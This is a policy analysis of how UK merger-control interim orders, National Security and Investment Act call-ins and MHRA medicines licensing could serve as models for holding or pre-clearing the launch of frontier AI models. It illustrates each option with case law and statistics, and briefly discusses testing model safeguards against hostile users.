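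The government of the country where a developer is based can do more, as the United States showed in 2026 when its intervention led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Without American cooperation, a British hold on a model that is useful for hacking could leave British defenders worse off than their attackers. The draft definition's exception for approved users would then be essential, because it would let the National Cyber Security Centre and the operators of hospitals and power stations use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems while the hold continued for everyone else. If a Chinese developer with no British presence published the weights, anyone could download them, and the authority's remaining task would be to help those operators fix their systems quickly.

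## Interim orders in UK merger control

The UK already has a standstill power for mergers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order merging companies to keep their businesses separate while it decides whether the deal harms competition. It needs this power because companies in the UK, unlike those in most other countries, may complete a merger without notifying the CMA or waiting for its approval. The CMA chooses which deals to investigate, so those that raise no concerns can go ahead at once.

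### How an order works

Under section 72 of the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can make an initial enforcement order only if it is considering whether to refer a merger for an in-depth investigation and has reasonable grounds to suspect that two businesses have merged or plan to. It does not have to suspect that the merger will do harm. In *Facebook v. CMA* (2021), the Court of Appeal called this threshold "very low". The order must aim to prevent "pre-emptive action", meaning anything that might prejudice the investigation or obstruct a remedy that the CMA later decides on. Selling a factory or combining the two companies' IT systems could count.

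The CMA's *Interim measures in merger investigations* (2025) sets out the current procedure. Officials send the companies a draft order and usually give them one working day to comment. If the deal has already closed, the CMA almost always uses a standard template instead of negotiating the wording. An early order normally lets a deal close but stops the buyer from integrating the business it has bought. It can also stop the deal from closing if closing would itself do lasting damage, for instance because key staff would leave.

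Under the template's hold-separate duties, the buyer must let the other business compete independently, keep it running as a going concern and leave its key staff in place. Day-to-day trading can continue. Every two weeks the chief executive of each company, or someone else the CMA accepts, must certify that the company has complied.

The CMA can also make the buyer appoint and pay for a monitoring trustee, an outside professional who checks compliance and reports to the authority. The companies normally have five working days to find one. If the CMA doubts that the acquired company's managers are independent, it can require a hold separate manager, who runs that company and answers to the CMA instead of the buyer. The CMA can also reverse steps the companies took before the order. When Tobii bought Smartbox, another maker of communication aids for disabled people, the CMA made Smartbox restart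 development projects and bring back products it had dropped.

A company that wants to do something the order forbids can apply for an exemption, known as a derogation. The CMA will typically grant one only if the step cannot wait for the decision on the merger and is clearly unlikely to affect a later remedy. If the step concerns the acquired business, it must also be strictly necessary to keep that business viable. The CMA gives its consent in writing, publishes it and never backdates it.

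The order has no fixed expiry date. The CMA can revoke it if it reaches a provisional view that the merger raises no concerns. Otherwise the order stays in force until the case ends, so the merger review deadlines are the main limit on its duration.

A company that breaks an order without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. For orders made since 1 January 2025, the CMA can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of daily turnover. An AI developer with annual turnover of £20 billion could owe up to £1 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each day it kept a model on sale.

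The government proposed further merger reforms in January 2026. *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (Adams, Bonné and colleagues, 2026) describes the aims as more predictable jurisdiction and more political accountability. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes*, committees of the CMA's board would replace the panels that decide in-depth cases, and the law would tighten the tests that determine which mergers the CMA can review. Those tests matter to interim orders because the threshold for making an order is low. A company's best protection from an unnecessary order may be that its merger falls outside the CMA's remit. An AI law with an equally low threshold for interim orders would depend just as heavily on its definition of a covered model.

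### Facebook's purchase of Giphy

Facebook bought Giphy, an online library of GIFs, for about $400 million on 15 May 2020. It did not notify the CMA, whose own staff spotted the deal. According to the CMA's *Decision to impose a penalty on Facebook, Inc* (2021), officials told Facebook on 5 June that the deal warranted an investigation, and on 9 June the CMA imposed the template order on both companies.

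The order applied to the whole of Facebook, which had more than 250 subsidiaries and about 50,000 employees. Facebook complained that it could not change key staff even in businesses unrelated to the deal, such as virtual reality software development in the United States. On 10 June it asked the CMA to lift several duties from its own businesses while keeping Giphy fully covered. It argued that the CMA could at most force it to sell Giphy, and that the remaining duties would protect that option.

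Facebook treated the CMA's response as a refusal, although the CMA said it could not decide without more evidence. The CMA asked repeatedly in June and July which of Facebook's activities had any connection with Giphy's. On 23 July Facebook replied that it had no further information to provide. Meanwhile, it certified its compliance every two weeks as if the CMA had already granted the exemption.

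In August Facebook took the case to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court that reviews the CMA's decisions. Facebook argued that the CMA's position was irrational, disproportionate and too uncertain in law. In November the tribunal rejected all three arguments and found the requests for information reasonable. But it added that Facebook appeared to have good grounds for calling the order "unnecessarily wide and burdensome", and that the CMA might agree once it had the evidence.

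The Court of Appeal upheld that judgment in May 2021. It held that a forced sale was not the CMA's only possible remedy. For example, if Facebook had scrapped its own library of animated stickers because it owned Giphy, the CMA could in theory have ordered it to reverse that decision. The court also agreed with the Tribunal that an interim order may prevent harm to competitors, suppliers and customers that could not be repaired after the investigation.

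The court reasoned that the CMA needs broad measures at first because it "has no information at the outset", and that it can narrow them later. The Act requires the CMA to consider the companies' objections as soon as reasonably practicable, but it can do that properly only if they answer its reasonable questions. The judges reviewed those questions for rationality, a lenient test, and called Facebook "the author of its own misfortune". They also thought section 72 was wide enough to authorise the template's terms. But Facebook had not challenged the template, so the case did not settle whether applying it to an entire global company was proportionate.

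The CMA began to narrow the order after Facebook submitted a more detailed request on 23 November 2020. A month later it released dormant subsidiaries and subsidiaries unrelated to GIFs. In February it released data centres and local advertising offices. The CMA granted a modified version of the wider exemption on 29 June 2021, 384 days after Facebook first asked. The courts blamed Facebook for the early delay, but the last 218 days came after it submitted the more detailed request. The two sides spent much of that time arguing over which activities were "GIF-related".

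In October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50 million for leaving parts of its business out of 27 compliance statements, and another £500,000 for twice replacing its chief compliance officer without consent. The CMA said the failure to report was deliberate. In a statement carried by The Independent's *Facebook fined £50 million in latest regulatory punishment over Giphy acquisition*, Facebook called the fine unfair and said the CMA had ultimately approved its approach. The £50 million fine was 0.09% of Facebook's worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum was roughly £2.8 billion.

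The following month the CMA decided that Facebook must undo the purchase. Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Competition Law* (2021) notes that this was almost 18 months after the CMA's first letter to the company.

### Electro Rent's lease

Electro Rent received exemptions much faster than Facebook. In January 2017 it bought Microlease, which also rented out electronic test equipment, and the CMA soon imposed an interim order. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *Electro Rent Corporation v Competition and Markets Authority* (2019) records three sets of requests. The CMA partly granted the first after 25 days, approved the second after 21 and approved the third the next day. These requests were narrower than Facebook's and concerned matters such as closing dormant companies and rebranding foreign subsidiaries.

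The CMA fined Electro Rent £100,000 for giving notice in March 2018, without the CMA's consent, to end the lease on its only UK premises. The company had earlier offered to transfer those premises to a buyer as part of its UK business. It had told the monitoring trustee before giving notice and thought the decision made commercial sense, but Brick Court Chambers reports that the Tribunal accepted neither point as a reasonable excuse.

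An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Its engineers might talk to AISI's testers every day during a hold, and an engineer could take a tester's encouraging remark as permission to open the model to more users. UK legislation should therefore specify who can grant an exemption and require that person to do it in writing.

### A template order for the launch in ten days

Suppose Parliament had given an authority a similar power over frontier models, and AISI reported its concerns about the US company's model ten days before the launch. The authority could send the company a draft order that afternoon and impose it the next day. Under the template, the company could not offer the model to people in the UK or publish its weights. It would have to keep AISI's access open, preserve its test records, report any theft of the weights and have a senior executive certify compliance every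 two weeks.

The company could then apply for exemptions like these:

| Proposed exemption | Evidence from the developer | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Access for trusted testers, such as hospital security teams | Who they are, and how quickly it can cut them off | Testers may not share their access |
| A version that cannot run code or connect to networks | AISI's tests show no more help with attacks than models already on sale | The missing tools stay off |
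| A low-risk feature, such as translation inside an existing app | Users cannot reach the model's other abilities through it | The company suspends the feature if someone finds a way round the limits |

The exemption for trusted testers would be the easiest to write because it depends on a list of names. The authority could grant it on the first day, as the CMA sometimes does when a company has made its case early. Exempting a feature is harder because the model that translates a document may also be able to write an attack program, and a determined user may get it to do so. Facebook and the CMA needed months to agree which activities related to GIFs, and a developer and a regulator could take at least as long to agree which features relate to hacking.

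The Court of Appeal's reason for allowing broad first orders would also apply less strongly to this company. The CMA knew very little about Giphy in June 2020, whereas AISI has already tested the model. If those tests found a problem only when the model could run code, the authority would struggle to explain why its first order also covered a version without that ability. It would have a much better case for a broad order against a developer that had refused all AISI testing, which would give companies a reason to keep cooperating before launch.

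### Time lost during a hold

A merger order protects assets that the CMA may later want to separate. Giphy stayed in business throughout the investigation, and if the CMA had cleared the deal, Facebook could still have combined the two companies, only later than planned. But a delayed model loses much of its commercial value because competitors catch up. If open models catch up after about six months, as CEPS expects, the 25 days that Electro Rent waited for its first exemption would use up about a seventh of the developer's lead, and a wait as long as Facebook's would be more than twice as long as the lead.

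This drawback is a good reason not to copy the CMA's low threshold. The CMA needs only to suspect that a merger exists, which is tolerable when the companies can carry on trading. If an AI authority needed only to suspect that a launch was coming, it could delay the release of every covered model, and the standstill power would become pre-clearance in practice. Parliament should instead require reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm, and set a short deadline for deciding on exemptions.

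The argument about preserving remedies is also stronger for publishing a model's weights than for a release the developer could later withdraw. While Giphy remained separate, the CMA could still make Facebook sell it. Publishing the weights would remove the equivalent remedy of withdrawing the model. A hold on a model that the developer could still withdraw would have to be justified instead by the harm users could do before the withdrawal. The Court of Appeal's point about harm that nobody could later put right offers some support for this, since a hospital cannot undo the theft of its patients' records. But the judges were interpreting a merger statute, so an AI law would need to state this purpose itself.

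An approach closer to the CMA's would let the company launch but forbid steps it could not reverse. The company might sell access to verified businesses, with the riskiest tools switched off and AISI monitoring for misuse, but it could not publish the weights. This would delay the company far less than a complete hold. Because this approach would depend on the company's safeguards, it would suit a case where AISI had moderate concerns about the model but had found the safeguards hard to defeat. If AISI had already defeated them, the authority would need to stop the launch.

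Fines may come too late to enforce such an order. The CMA fined Facebook 16 months after the company's first incomplete compliance statement, and could still order it to sell Giphy afterwards. But a developer that launched a dangerous model in breach of a hold could cause lasting harm within days. The authority would therefore need the power to seek an urgent injunction, a court order whose breach can be punished as contempt, as soon as it learned that the developer intended to launch.

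## Approval of acquisitions under the National Security and Investment Act

The CMA has to find out about mergers for itself, but the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022, requires buyers to get a minister's permission before they complete acquisitions in the most sensitive parts of the economy. It also lets ministers call in almost any other deal that might threaten national security. An AI law could similarly combine pre-clearance for a defined class of releases with a discretionary power over the rest.

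### The sensitive sectors

Regulations list 17 areas of the economy, including defence, energy, data infrastructure and AI. Anyone who wants to buy more than 25% of a company active in one of them must notify the Investment Security Unit, a government team that moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department in July 2026. Shoosmiths' *National Security & Investment Act (updated)* notes that the duty applies to deals of any size. It covers British as well as foreign buyers, but not purchases of assets such as patents or machinery. Lewis Silkin's *National Security And Investment Act 2021* explains that buyers can notify the unit of those purchases voluntarily.

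The AI category was too wide because it covered companies that merely used off-the-shelf AI. Ministers consulted on new definitions in 2025 and published their response in March 2026 as the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). They decided to limit the category mostly to companies that create or modify AI systems, and to exclude licensed third-party systems and some routine testing. Some respondents asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government's list of changes did not include one. Others wanted the rules on testing to focus on sensitive work, such as safety and security tests of frontier models, and ministers agreed to reconsider which kinds of testing matter for national security. A buyer might therefore need approval to take over a company that tests frontier models,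 but developers do not need approval to release them.

The changes still needed secondary legislation in late September 2026, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI. That was 14 months after the consultation opened. Frontier models change much faster than that, so an AI law would need a quicker way to update its definition of a covered model.

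### Call-in, interim orders and final orders

A minister can call in a deal if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security. The High Court quotes this test from the Act in *R (FTDI Holding Ltd) v Chancellor of Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). The test is stricter than in merger control, where the CMA can make an interim order without suspecting any harm, but it is still easy to meet because the minister need only reasonably suspect that the deal "may" create a risk.

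While reviewing a deal, the minister can make an interim order to prevent or reverse steps that might undermine the review. These orders matter most when the deal did not need approval, because the buyer could otherwise complete it and start moving staff or technology abroad. After the review, the minister either clears the deal or makes a final order, which can block it, undo it or attach conditions. To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied that the deal probably creates a risk to national security, which is easier to show than probable harm, and must reasonably consider the terms necessary and proportionate.

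Conditions on approval vary with the risk. For example, RUSI reports that the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience had to keep manufacturing in the UK and supplying from there. The law firm Katten says the usual terms include information-security controls and limits on transferring data or intellectual property. Ministers rarely block an acquisition outright. In June 2026 they stopped the Chinese company Shenzhen HYT from buying TTG, which supplies communications equipment and services to the emergency services. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Investment Screening* (2026), that was the eighth block since the regime began.

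Ministers could already use the call-in power against the sale of a model's weights to a particular buyer, because the power covers intangible assets as well as companies. To use it against a public launch, a minister would have to argue that each subscriber is acquiring an asset, and a court would probably expect clearer wording in the Act if Parliament had meant it to cover that.

### A large caseload with few interventions

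The government's latest annual figures for the regime cover the year to March 2026 and come from the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) and Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* give further detail.

| Stage | Number in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324, of which 1,135 were mandatory |
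| Notifications reviewed | 1,220 |
| Cleared after the first review | 1,166 (95.6%) |
| Called in after notification | 54 (4.4%) |
| Called in without notification | 6 |
| Final orders | 9 |
| Deals blocked | 1 |

The number of notifications reviewed rose by 44% in two years, from 847 to 1,220, while the share called in stayed between 4.4% and 4.5%. The caseload was fairly predictable. Before the regime started, the government forecast 1,000 to 1,800 notifications and 70 to 95 call-ins a year, according to Shoosmiths.

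Officials can clear most deals quickly because they can learn a lot about the risk from the notification form, including who the buyer is and what the target company does. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese investors were involved in 2% of accepted notifications but 30% of call-ins. The figures for British investors were 72% and 52%. Ministers were therefore roughly 20 times as likely to call in a deal with a Chinese investor as one with a British investor. Officials could learn much less about what an AI model can do from its name and its developer's name. An AI authority would need test results before it could sort releases this quickly, so the law would have to require developers to submit them with the notification.

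The only deal blocked that year shows why the government needs a call-in power as well as a notification duty. A Chinese-backed buyer wanted technology belonging to Versarien, a British graphene company. The mandatory notification rules didn't cover the deal because the buyer was acquiring assets rather than the company itself.

If an AI authority called in 4.4% of 40 releases, it would review about two a year. The share would probably be higher, since a list of the most capable models would contain fewer routine cases than a list of company takeovers. The figures also don't show whether officials cleared any deals they should have stopped. Although officials rarely intervened, 1,166 notified deals had to wait for clearance. Mitchell and colleagues found that officials took an average of 11 working days just to accept a mandatory notification as complete, up from seven a year earlier, and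 that the government blamed the larger caseload.

### Why voidness would not stop a launch

If a buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is void and the buyer does not legally own the shares. The buyer therefore cannot safely vote with them, sell them or use them as security for a loan. This gives banks and lawyers good reason to insist on approval before any money is paid, even if no official is monitoring the deal.

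The Act also provides criminal and civil penalties, which Shoosmiths puts at a maximum of five years in prison and a fine of £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers had not fined anyone by September 2026. In 2025–26 officials identified 42 potential offences of completing a deal without approval, but they accepted assurances that the companies had taken steps to prevent a repeat. They also received 42 applications to validate such deals afterwards, as the Act allows. The rule that makes these deals void probably explains many of the applications, since a company that finds out it may not own what it paid for has a strong reason to apply.

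Ministers can also undo a share purchase years later. FTDI Holding, a British company with Chinese state-backed owners, bought 80.2% of a Scottish semiconductor business in December 2021, weeks before the approval rules took effect. Ministers called the deal in for review almost two years later and ordered FTDI Holding to sell in November 2024. They approved a new buyer for the shares in July 2026. The business now has a new owner, but the sale cannot remove any knowledge of its technology that FTDI Holding gained.

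Unlike an acquisition, a model launch can take effect without legal recognition. If Parliament declared an unapproved launch void, the developer might lose the right to collect subscription fees, but the model would still answer requests. Customers could also lose their contractual rights, including promises about how the developer handles their data. The rule would make almost no difference to a free app or to weights that anyone can download.

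Australia has decided that automatic voidness is the wrong remedy even for mergers. It introduced the rule in January 2026, and A&O Shearman's *Proposed changes to Australia's merger control regime* (2026) reports that six months later the government proposed replacing it with a court process. Parliament passed the change in September, according to MLex's *Legislation proposing changes to new merger regime passes Australian parliament* (2026).

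A British AI law could instead make it an offence to release a covered model without approval. The 2021 Act's £10 million alternative to a turnover-based fine would be worth copying, because 5% of turnover would be a small fine for a start-up that gives its weights away. A clear ban would also make it much easier to get an injunction before a launch, since the authority would only have to show that the company was about to release a covered model without approval. Without the ban, it might have to persuade a judge within days that the model was dangerous.

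### Secrecy and legal challenges

The Act does not define national security. Ministers must publish a statement on how they expect to use the call-in power, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK National Security Act 2021* (2021) calls the first one "very high level". According to the statement, it gave as much detail as the sensitivity of the subject allowed. Ministers also publish a notice of each final order, usually with only a brief account of the risk. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a minister defended this approach to a Commons committee, arguing that the government is open about which sectors it examines and that each case is too individual for general rules.

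Companies have found these decisions hard to overturn. They normally have 28 days to apply for judicial review, instead of the usual three months. The High Court rejected the first challenge under the Act, by the investment firm LetterOne, and the second, by FTDI Holding, according to CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*. In FTDI Holding's case, the court found a flaw in the government's procedure but still upheld the order, as Zar explains in *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime*. Judges defer heavily to ministers on national security because ministers have access to intelligence and answer to Parliament for their decisions.

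Secrecy is harder to justify for an AI model than for an acquisition. A minister who blocks a foreign investor may be relying on intelligence that the investor must not see, but the main evidence against a model would be tests of the developer's own product. The authority could usually give the developer the full results and publish a shorter version that would not help attackers. It might have to withhold some material, such as classified weapons knowledge that testers used to write their questions. Developers also need clearer standards than most investors do, because they release new models regularly and have to design each one to pass.

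Ministerial decisions also carry a risk of political influence. A minister could clear a model to please an investor, or hold one to gain leverage in a trade dispute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that the same reorganisation moved the Investment Security Unit to the business department and put AISI in the Cabinet Office. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner saw no sign that the unit would intervene less in its new department. For AI, Parliament could require AISI to publish its recommendation, so that a minister who rejected it would have to explain why.

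### The launch in ten days under a similar law

Under an AI law modelled on the 2021 Act, the US company would have had to notify officials of its launch well in advance. If it filed only now, with ten days to go, officials working at the Investment Security Unit's average pace would not have accepted the notification as complete by the planned launch date. The company could not lawfully release the model in the meantime and, as under the Act, a missed deadline would not count as approval.

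Officials would have 30 working days after accepting the notification to clear the launch or call it in. AISI's findings would easily justify a call-in, even though the company disputes them. An interim order would add little beyond duties such as preserving test records, because the launch would already be unlawful without approval.

The minister could then approve the launch, block it or impose conditions. Eight of the nine final orders in 2025–26 let the deal go ahead with conditions, and the minister could often do the same for a model, for instance by limiting sales to verified businesses. Conditions on a model would need more frequent checks than conditions on a takeover, because each update could change what the model can do.

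If a model was too small to need approval, the authority would have to rely on the call-in power, which would work only if it heard about the model in time. The Investment Security Unit found six unnotified deals in 2025–26 by monitoring the market. An AI authority could watch developers' announcements and take tips from researchers, but a small company might publish its weights without announcing the release first, and a call-in would then come too late.

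## Marketing authorisation for medicines

Medicines licensing is the fullest form of pre-clearance in British law. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* prohibit anyone from selling, supplying or offering an unauthorised medicine, with a few exceptions. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses medicines on behalf of ministers, must study the results of years of research before authorising a medicine, whereas the Investment Security Unit can clear most acquisitions after reading a form.

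Britain once relied on voluntary cooperation for medicines too. In 1963, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, and manufacturers promised not to sell a new medicine without its agreement. AI developers have not made a comparable promise to AISI. Parliament replaced the voluntary arrangement for medicines with compulsory licensing, which began in 1971.

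### From clinical trials to monitoring after launch

A company first studies a new medicine in the laboratory and in animals, then tests it in people. It uses early trials to identify side effects and find a suitable dose. A larger trial usually compares the medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment. Before that trial starts, the company chooses an endpoint, the measure it will use to judge success, such as the number of patients who survive for a year. Choosing the endpoint in advance makes it harder for the company to search the data afterwards for a flattering result.

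The company then sends the MHRA a dossier on the trials, the earlier studies and the manufacturing process. The MHRA's *Established medicines marketing authorisation application process changes* (2024) explains that officials first check whether an application is complete and refuse it if required data are missing. Specialist assessors examine the complete applications and put questions to the company. The MHRA can take advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, a committee of independent experts, and must consult it before refusing an application over safety, quality or efficacy. The company can respond to the objections.

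Under regulation 58 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, the MHRA may grant an authorisation only if it thinks the applicant has "established" that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh the risks to patients and the public. The medicine's composition must also match the application. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, and if its trial is inconclusive, the MHRA must refuse, even if nobody has shown that the medicine does harm. Under a standstill power, the same uncertainty would often favour the developer. The MHRA has a target of 210 days for its decision, not counting time the company spends answering questions, and a late decision does not count as approval.

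After launch, the company must keep collecting reports of side effects, and doctors and patients can also report them to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The agency can add warnings or withdraw the authorisation. The company also needs permission for most significant changes to the product. In September 2026, the median decision took 15 days for a minor change and 62 days for a major one (MHRA, 2026). With the same wait for major changes, an AI developer that made one every month would usually have the next version of its model ready before it could release the last one.

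### Faster and conditional routes

British medicines law has several ways to shorten the wait, and each has a possible equivalent for AI.

| Route | How it saves time | Possible equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional authorisation | The company launches before its evidence is complete and must finish the studies afterwards | A one-year licence with close monitoring and further tests |
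| Rolling review | Assessors read each part of the dossier as the company finishes it | AISI tests early versions while training continues |
| Recognition of a foreign approval | The MHRA relies on another regulator's assessment | The authority relies on an American evaluation |
| Temporary authorisation | The MHRA allows supply of an unlicensed medicine in an emergency | Network defenders get a model during a wave of attacks |

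Conditional authorisation is for medicines that meet a serious unmet need. It lasts a year and the company can renew it. The main risk is that once the product is on sale, the company has less reason to finish its studies and the regulator may hesitate to withdraw it from patients who depend on it. An AI authority could face the same pressure from businesses that had built products on a conditionally approved model. The authority should never use this route for open-weight models, because it could not recall them if it refused a renewal.

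A company can also ask the MHRA to prioritise its application. It must send a letter of no more than three pages, including evidence of the medicine's benefits, and the MHRA charges no extra fee (*Apply for a licence to market a medicine in the UK*, 2025). An AI developer could make a similar request for a model that finds software vulnerabilities, if it offered the model to defenders first.

Recognising foreign approvals saves the MHRA the most work. It can publish a list of countries whose assessments it will consider, and it can adopt some European Commission findings without re-examining them. Its targets for recognising foreign approvals are 60 or 110 days, depending on the route, and the median times in September 2026 were 60 and 109 days. Ministers have gone further for medical devices. Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026)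 reports that patients will keep access to devices already approved for the EU market.

An AI authority with few testers would have good reason to share the work in this way, especially as most frontier models come from abroad. But it would need a foreign decision to recognise, and American reviews are voluntary. A foreign government may also want its own developers to succeed. The MHRA's power to limit recognition to particular countries and procedures would therefore be worth copying.

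Regulation 174, in *Exceptions to requirement for marketing authorisation etc*, provides an emergency route by allowing temporary supply in response to the suspected or confirmed spread of dangers such as pathogens, chemical agents or nuclear radiation. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* also let the MHRA attach conditions. Unlike a simple ban, this route accounts for the risk that keeping a product off the market during an emergency could do more harm than its side effects.

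### The Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine

The MHRA used regulation 174 to authorise the Pfizer/BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020. The companies had run a trial with about 43,000 participants, half of whom received the vaccine. Of the 170 people who fell ill with Covid-19 at least a week after their second dose, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, so the vaccine had reduced cases by 95%.

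The MHRA received the final trial data on 23 November and reached its decision nine days later. It could decide this quickly because the companies had sent earlier results during the autumn and assessors had already examined them. The Commission on Human Medicines also reviewed the evidence before the decision. The United States authorised the vaccine nine days after Britain, and the EU ten days after that.

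The companies could move this fast and still run the main trial because they had agreed with regulators what it should measure, and because the virus was spreading so fast that enough participants fell ill within months. An AI authority could copy the early access and parallel work, but it would also need to agree the tests with the developer in advance, because nine days would not be long enough to devise a way to measure a new ability and then measure it.

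The first patients received the vaccine on 8 December. Two health workers with a history of serious allergies had severe reactions that day, and on 9 December the MHRA advised people with a history of significant allergic reactions not to take it. The trial had excluded people who had reacted severely to earlier vaccines. It was also too small to detect very rare effects reliably. With about 21,700 people vaccinated, a reaction affecting one person in 10,000 would have had roughly an 11% chance of not appearing.

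The MHRA could respond in time because nurses gave the injections one by one and could treat a reaction immediately. An AI company can open an API to millions of users in an hour and may not learn of an attack for weeks. Trusted access would make a model launch more like the vaccine's gradual rollout, provided the first users reported problems quickly.

### The costs of slow and hurried reviews

By the end of 2023 the MHRA had a large backlog. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA approvals miss targets by more than 100 days, data show* reports that decisions on established medicines, mostly new versions of existing drugs, took an average of 333 days on the national route in January 2024, 59% over the 210-day limit. If an AI authority overran a 60-day review by the same proportion, the developer would wait 95 days, about half of the six-month lead that CEPS thinks a frontier model has over open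 competitors.

The agency changed its procedures in March 2024, and by October it had dealt with 1,109 of the 1,167 applications in the original backlog, according to the MHRA (2024). A manufacturers' trade body quoted in Pharmacy Business said that the MHRA cleared the backlog in early 2025 and that national approval times were the best in a decade. In September 2026 the agency decided every national application on time. The median wait was 200 days for established medicines and 86 for medicines with a new active ingredient. New ingredients presumably need more scrutiny, so the wait seems to depend heavily on queues and priorities.

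In 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell compared new drugs in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, when Britain still relied mainly on its voluntary committee and American law already required proof of efficacy. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain as in the United States. Wardell called the difference the "drug lag". The comparison shows that American patients waited longer, but it does not measure how much the wait harmed them, since some of the drugs may have been little better than existing treatments.

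*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) examined American laws that charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers and set deadlines for decisions. It estimated that earlier access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. These figures favour faster reviews, but they depend on assumptions about how much each drug helped and include only the most serious safety failures.

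*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later received a serious new warning or a safety alert, or were withdrawn. The rate of these events was 2.2 times as high for products with accelerated approval, which rests on early signs of benefit, and 1.9 times as high for those approved close to a legal deadline. But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

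The study cannot prove that deadlines caused the problems, and officials may have finished quickly when the evidence was unusually clear. But its results suggest that short reviews are not dangerous in themselves. Weak evidence and last-minute decisions are more worrying, and both are likely if an AI authority has few staff and a developer files its test results late.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

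The MHRA authorises a medicine for a stated use, but a frontier model has no stated use, as AEI objected. This is a difference of degree, since doctors can also prescribe medicines for unapproved uses. But those doctors are trained and accountable, whereas anyone with an account can ask a model to do something its developer never considered.

A drug trial measures an outcome that doctors already care about. AI testers have to choose substitutes, such as the share of simulated attacks a model completes, and cannot be sure how well these predict real harm. Tablets in an approved batch should also be the same as those in the trial, whereas a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards overnight.

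The comparison also leaves out hostile users. An AI model's safeguard can fail because someone has studied how it was tested, whereas a blood-pressure tablet does not become more dangerous that way. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about one time in 1,000. A million attempts could still produce up to about 1,000 successes, and attackers could share any method that worked.

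Supporters of pre-clearance can reply that an authority could assess a model against a list of specific dangerous capabilities instead of certifying it as safe for every purpose. The list might include breaking into a well-defended network without expert help or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. For each capability, the developer would have to show that its model lacks it or that its safeguards hold up against skilled testers for an agreed time. The US company with a launch in ten days would have to rebut AISI's finding on cyber attacks or strengthen its safeguards before launching.

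This version answers much of the objection about stated uses, because the authority would be judging a short list of harms. It would miss any danger not on the list. Proving that a model lacks an ability would still be difficult, although testers could make it less so by removing the model's refusals and giving it the best available tools.

An AI law need not copy the requirement to prove efficacy. The MHRA has to check efficacy because a patient cannot easily tell whether a tablet lowered the risk of a stroke, whereas a business can usually find out for itself whether a model writes good software. The AI authority would still have to consider a model's benefits when deciding whether to tolerate a risk, but it should not refuse a harmless model because it is mediocre.

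### AI medical devices that change after approval

The MHRA already regulates software that its makers keep changing. The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains that AI counts as a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. Most devices do not need an MHRA licence. Private organisations called approved bodies certify the riskier ones, and manufacturers can self-declare that low-risk devices meet the rules. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports an expert commission's concern that many AI products enter the market through self-declaration, with little known about their risks.

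Regulators can approve medical AI on a large scale. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024. Most of these are narrow tools, however, and a significant change to one may need a fresh assessment, which can discourage a manufacturer from fixing a model that performs badly for some patients.

The MHRA proposes using predetermined change control plans. Before launch, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the limits on them and the tests each new version must pass. It can then make those changes without seeking further approval. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada have agreed five principles for such plans, though British law does not yet formally provide for them.

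In February 2026 the MHRA tested the idea at a workshop with regulators, doctors and manufacturers. One test case was an NHS tool that uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes. In *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, Templeman-Coleman (2026) asked whether a plan could cover replacing the underlying model, for instance upgrading from Claude 3.7 to 4.6. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants thought it usually could not, but that a plan might cover small changes to the tool's instructions if performance stayed within agreed limits.

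Participants also warned that a series of minor updates could add up to a different product, and said a plan should state when their combined effect requires a new assessment. They wanted manufacturers to be able to return to an earlier version, and thought a plan should not cover changes nobody could monitor. These were opinions from a workshop, not MHRA policy or the results of a trial.

A frontier developer could use such a plan for security fixes, stronger refusals and small adjustments to an approved model, but not to skip the review of a much more capable successor, the release that most needs checking. The authority would have to compare each update with the version it first approved. Otherwise a developer could make ten small improvements in hacking ability, each within the permitted margin, and end up with a model that would have failed the original review.

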